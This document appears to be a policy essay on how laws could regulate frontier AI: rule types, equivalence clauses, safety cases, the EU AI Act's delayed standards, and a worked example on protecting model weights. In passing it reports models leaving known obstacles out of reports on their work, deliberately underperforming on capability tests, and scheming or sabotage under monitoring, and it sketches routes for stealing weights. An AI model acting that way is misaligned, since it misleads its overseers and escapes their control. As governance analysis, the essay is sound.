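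OpenAI's decision is a less helpful model for a legal pass mark. The company could weigh many results together and didn't have to justify a cutoff to a court. Its standards also allowed some doubt about the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. A regulator with a fixed limit would have had to decide in advance how many such omissions to allow.

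### Matching the rule to the harm

Coglianese and Lazer's test for a performance standard, that the government can measure the result at reasonable cost, gives different answers for different harms:

| Harm | How well a test can measure it | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong answers | Well, because they are common and easy to grade | A limit on wrong answers and a minimum of right ones |
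| Failing to mention that a tool was broken or a file missing | Fairly well, because testers can break the tool themselves | A limit on the failure rate |
| Giving dangerous help to a determined attacker | Partly, because attackers keep finding new methods | A minimum level of resistance, with repeated attack tests |
| Having a dangerous ability, such as advanced hacking | Fairly well, if the model tries its best | A threshold that triggers further duties |
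| Rare sabotage or planned deception | Poorly | Required monitoring, isolation and gradual release |

A benchmark that has become too easy to rank the best models can still show whether a model has a dangerous ability. Zero Energy may soon be useless for ranking, but a model that solves it can still break into a well-defended network. The main worry is that a model will refuse the test or hide what it can do. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in tests of dangerous abilities, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong review of the system card. A model therefore can't look less capable by refusing, though it could still give a wrong answer on purpose.

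For sabotage and planned deception, regulators must rely mainly on procedures and management-based rules, because these can reduce harm even when nobody knows the failure rate. OpenAI took precautions of this kind with GPT-6 Astra. It encrypted the model's saved versions, restricted its use inside the company at first, and monitored all work in which the model used tools, with staff on call to stop it. Much of that monitoring depends on reading the model's chain of thought, so a law that copied the procedure in detail would also restrict developers to models that reason in readable text.

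## Ways to write a rule that admits better methods

A law can require a known precaution, such as reading a model's chain of thought, and still allow a better one if it specifies how another method can qualify. Legislators in other fields have tried several ways of doing this.

### Equivalence clauses

An equivalence clause lets a firm use a method other than the required one if the firm shows that its method is at least as safe. SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, has such a clause. Where the treaty requires a particular fitting or material, a government may accept a substitute if trials or other evidence show that the substitute is at least as effective. The government must report the details to the International Maritime Organization, which passes them on to other governments.

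American vehicle law has a narrower version, under which NHTSA can exempt cars with a new safety feature that protects people at least as well as the standard does, but the maker may sell only 2,500 of them a year. The law sets no deadline for a decision, so Volkswagen waited more than five years for an answer on adaptive beams.

An equivalence clause can also let safety decline gradually. Suppose tests can't detect a 5 percent loss of safety, and each new device only has to match the one before it. After ten generations, the latest device could have 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, of the original's safety. American rules for many medical devices have this weakness, because a maker can win clearance by showing "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market. DePuy's ASR XL hip implant reached patients this way without a clinical trial, and the company recalled it in 2010 because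 too many patients needed a second operation. Comparing every new method with a fixed level of safety is safer.

### Registers and expiry dates

A public register lists the methods a regulator has accepted, so any firm can use them without justifying them again. Examples include NHTSA's register of headlamp bulbs and NIST's list of approved encryption methods for federal agencies. NIST holds open competitions for new entries and retires old ones.

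A register can also spread a bad method. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, that cryptographers soon suspected of containing a back door for American intelligence. NIST did not advise against using it until 2013, after leaked documents had strengthened the suspicion. A register therefore needs a quick way to suspend an entry.

An expiry date forces someone to justify a rule again, and who has to do it depends on what expires. In 1973 NHTSA put an expiry date on its permission for rectangular headlamps, so companies that tried the new shape took the risk that the permission would lapse, while round lamps stayed legal indefinitely. If the sealed-beam requirement itself had had an expiry date, defenders of the old lamp would have had to argue for keeping the requirement.

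Regulators often let expiry dates slip. The EU restricts lead and other hazardous substances in electronics but grants temporary exemptions for uses that have no good substitute. If a company applies for renewal in time, the exemption continues until the European Commission decides, and many that were due to end in July 2021 were still in force years later. But a safety rule that does lapse on schedule may leave the public unprotected. A legislature can avoid this by letting the approved method expire while the general duty stays in force.

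For AI, an expiry tied to events may be more useful than a fixed expiry date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A major model update could then end an approval within days.

### Duties to follow the state of the art

A duty to follow the state of the art becomes stricter as methods improve, without any amendment. German law distinguishes three levels of such a duty:

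- The "generally accepted rules of technology" are methods that most practitioners use and have found to work.
- The "state of the art" covers the most advanced methods that have proved workable, even if few firms use them.
- The "state of science and technology" covers whatever precautions the latest research shows to be necessary, even if engineers can't yet build them.

German nuclear law uses the strictest level, requiring precautions that match the "state of science and technology." In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld that wording in a case about a reactor at Kalkar, partly because an open term keeps up with new knowledge better than a fixed rule.

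The choice of level would matter a great deal for AI. Reading a model's chain of thought might count as generally accepted. Anthropic's monitors that translate a model's activations into text would probably count as state of the art. If research showed that safety required a complete explanation of how a network works, the strictest level would block every model, because nobody can give such an explanation.

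Regulators and courts tend to judge the state of the art by what firms already do, so a whole industry can fall behind together. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats had no working radios to receive weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few other tugs carried radios, but an American appeals court held the tugs' owners liable because an entire industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices."

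The duty has a mixed effect on invention. A developer that discovers a better safeguard may have to adopt it everywhere, so it has a reason to keep the discovery secret. But its rivals would have to adopt the safeguard too, so a developer that can use it cheaply gains by publishing it.

### Safety cases

In a safety case, an operator argues that its system is safe enough for a particular use by dividing that claim into smaller ones and giving evidence for each. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Britain extended it to offshore oil after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The regulator judges the argument, so it can accept a new design that isn't on a list of approved designs.

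The usual failure of a safety case is "paper safety", in which the document only confirms what its writers already believed. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared its recent safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for about 30 years.

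In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both an awareness of its situation and the stealth of a highly skilled person to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on this case for three months. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), reports that the case did not define severe harm, specify which employees would use the model, or state how long the conclusion would hold. The reviewers also disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers,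 and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither incident required stealth. Knight's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so CrowdStrike is the stronger example. Both were accidents, but a model with the same access could do similar damage on purpose.

The reviewers could find this weak premise because DeepMind had published its reasoning step by step, whereas a list of test scores would not have revealed the premise. Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that developers usually write AI safety cases at the end of development and argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers also test their products, but they rely on careful decisions throughout development. An AI developer that followed their example would start its safety case before training, when it could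 still decide against an architecture that hides the model's reasoning.

### Europe's New Approach

The European Community once tried to write technical details directly into its product laws. National governments had to agree unanimously, and a single law could take many years. In May 1985 the governments adopted a "New Approach", under which legislation would state only essential requirements, such as that a toy must not expose a child to a risk of suffocation. European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, would then write technical standards that meet those requirements.

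If a maker follows one of these "harmonized" standards, its product is presumed to comply with the law. The maker can instead use another method if it shows that the product meets the essential requirements. This works like an equivalence clause, except that the maker compares its method with the law's aim rather than with the standard. Governments can challenge a standard they think is inadequate.

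In practice, a voluntary standard can become hard to avoid. A maker that departs from it has to prove compliance in its own way, may have to pay an outside body to check that proof, and must still persuade customers who look for the familiar standard. The system also depends on the standards being ready when the law takes effect.

### Standards under the AI Act

The EU AI Act uses this approach for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act requires such AI to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard is supposed to tell companies how to do that.

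The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing on how the law is taking effect, the Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and the rest are still in development. The first standard covers how companies that provide AI systems organize their work to manage quality, which drafters may have found easier to agree on than how to test an AI system.

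The delay was one reason the EU amended the Act. The Council gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The rules for uses such as hiring now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only provide more time. Without that time, companies would have had to prove compliance with no accepted method for doing so, but the extension doesn't ensure that the standards will suit the AI systems of 2028.

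The European Parliament briefing adds that by October 2026 the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to the voluntary code of practice instead, but only a harmonized standard creates the presumption of compliance. Frontier developers therefore have more freedom but less certainty than makers of high-risk systems will have.

Who writes the standards is also in dispute. In November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how they are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

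### Who should fill in the detail

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risks at an acceptable level, and having regulators and outside experts watch closely how developers apply them. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. Specific rules would gradually replace the principles as good practices emerged and regulators gained expertise. Some rules could be specific from the start, such as those on what a developer must report about a model. Detailed rules for testing would have to wait, because the methods are immature and developers know their own models best. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) also favors a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI in Britain.

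The proposal makes sense for a young field, but its last step, the shift to rules, is safe only if practices have stopped changing quickly or the rules include a route for new methods. The sealed beam came about in much the same way, when states that had been testing various lamps settled on the best design of the time.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, prefers competing private bodies to a single government regulator. A government commission would license these bodies, and each would write its own standards and audit the developers that chose to join. In return, those developers would be protected from most lawsuits over harm from users misusing their models. Ball argues that a single regulator would be slow to adopt new technology and would give every threatened industry one place to lobby against AI.

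Private bodies competing for developers could attract them with easy standards. Ball would discourage this by letting the commission revoke a negligent body's license, which would remove the legal protection of every developer it had certified. The threat may not be credible, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Revoking one license could expose several of them to lawsuits at once, including some that had done nothing wrong, so officials might hesitate. New Zealand's private building certifiers faced a similar temptation to be lenient.

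Brundage and colleagues focus on who checks a company's work. Independent auditors would see confidential information and choose their own criteria instead of accepting the company's. The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. New Zealand lacked this oversight. Auditors still need something to audit against, so this proposal complements the other two.

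### Enforcement and company size

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that principles are harder and more expensive to enforce than specific rules. An inspector could check a sealed beam's diameter with a ruler, but deciding whether a model's security is adequate takes experts. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took one person about four months of work. If five developers each released four models a year, reviews on that scale would occupy about seven people full-time. A regulator could afford that, though reviews that included confidential evidence would take longer. Vague duties are also hard to defend in court, and a regulator may apply them more harshly to some firms than others.

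Flexible rules can favor large firms because arguing for a new method costs about the same whatever a company's size. A $2 million safety case would equal 10 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 million, but only 0.02 percent for one that takes in $10 billion. Schuett and colleagues would limit the burden by applying their scheme only to frontier developers. Another remedy is to keep an accepted standard method that smaller firms can follow.

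### Protecting a model's weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without its safeguards, at a small fraction of what it cost to train. Suppose a legislature wants developers to protect the weights of unreleased models. One real technique is to limit how fast data can leave the building:

time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ speed of the connection

A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 billion bytes. Copying it over a connection limited to one million bytes a second would take about nine days, during which guards might notice.

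Now suppose a developer invents a different method, which splits the weights between two sites so that neither holds a working copy. Each kind of rule, again in made-up wording, would treat this method differently:

| Kind of rule | Requirement | Is split storage allowed? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design standard | The developer shall keep the weights in one data center whose outgoing connection carries at most one million bytes a second. | No | An employee could carry out a copy on a drive. |
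| Procedure standard | Twice a year, the developer shall give outside testers 30 days to try to steal the weights and shall file their report. | Yes | The developer need not fix what the testers find. |
| Performance standard | Professional attackers with $1 million and an ordinary employee's access shall fail to copy the weights within 60 days. | Yes, if the attackers fail | A foreign intelligence service has more money and time. |
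| Management-based rule | The developer shall list the ways to steal the weights, write a plan against them, follow it and revise it every year. | Yes, if its own analysis supports it | The plan may be poor. |

The number in the design standard would also become outdated. If thieves learned to compress the weights to half a byte per parameter without spoiling the model, they could copy it in just over two days.

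The performance standard gives weaker assurance than it seems to. By the statistics used for tests with no failures, one unsuccessful attack rules out only attack success rates above 95 percent. Ten unsuccessful attacks by independent teams would lower that limit to about 26 percent and cost $10 million.

Schuett and colleagues place security requirements midway between principles and rules. The details vary between companies, but national security agencies know a great deal about attackers and could help write them. A combined rule might read:

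1. The developer shall protect the weights so that a skilled team would need at least ten weeks to steal them by the easiest route.
2. A developer that correctly uses a method on the public register meets this duty.
3. A developer may propose another method by filing a safety case that covers every known route, with results from attackers whom the regulator chooses.
4. The regulator shall decide within 60 days. It may refuse only if the evidence is incomplete or the easiest route would take less than ten weeks.
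5. While it waits, the developer may use the new method for less capable models.
6. Each entry on the register lapses after two years unless new tests support it, and the regulator may suspend an entry at once if someone defeats the method.

The wording of the first clause matters. Suppose experts made these estimates of how long a theft would take:

| Route | One site with a slow connection | Weights split between two sites |
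|---|---|---|
| Help from employees | 10 weeks | 30 weeks, because the thief needs help at both sites |
| Attack over the network | 40 weeks | 25 weeks, because the thief can also attack the link between the sites |

The combined rule would accept split storage because a thief will choose the easiest route, and split storage raises the time that route takes from 10 weeks to 25. A clause that required a new method to be at least as good on every route would reject split storage because it does worse over the network.

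Nobody can measure these times exactly, so the regulator has to judge the argument as well as the test results. Unlike NHTSA with headlamp bulbs, it also can't publish everything. An encryption method can be public because its security depends on a secret key, but publishing a data center's layout and its guards' routines would help a thief. The register could describe the general method and keep those details confidential.

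The combined rule also leaves open what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Automatic approval could put the weights at risk, and automatic refusal would let the regulator block a method by doing nothing. One compromise is to keep the old method in place but let the developer ask a court to order a decision.
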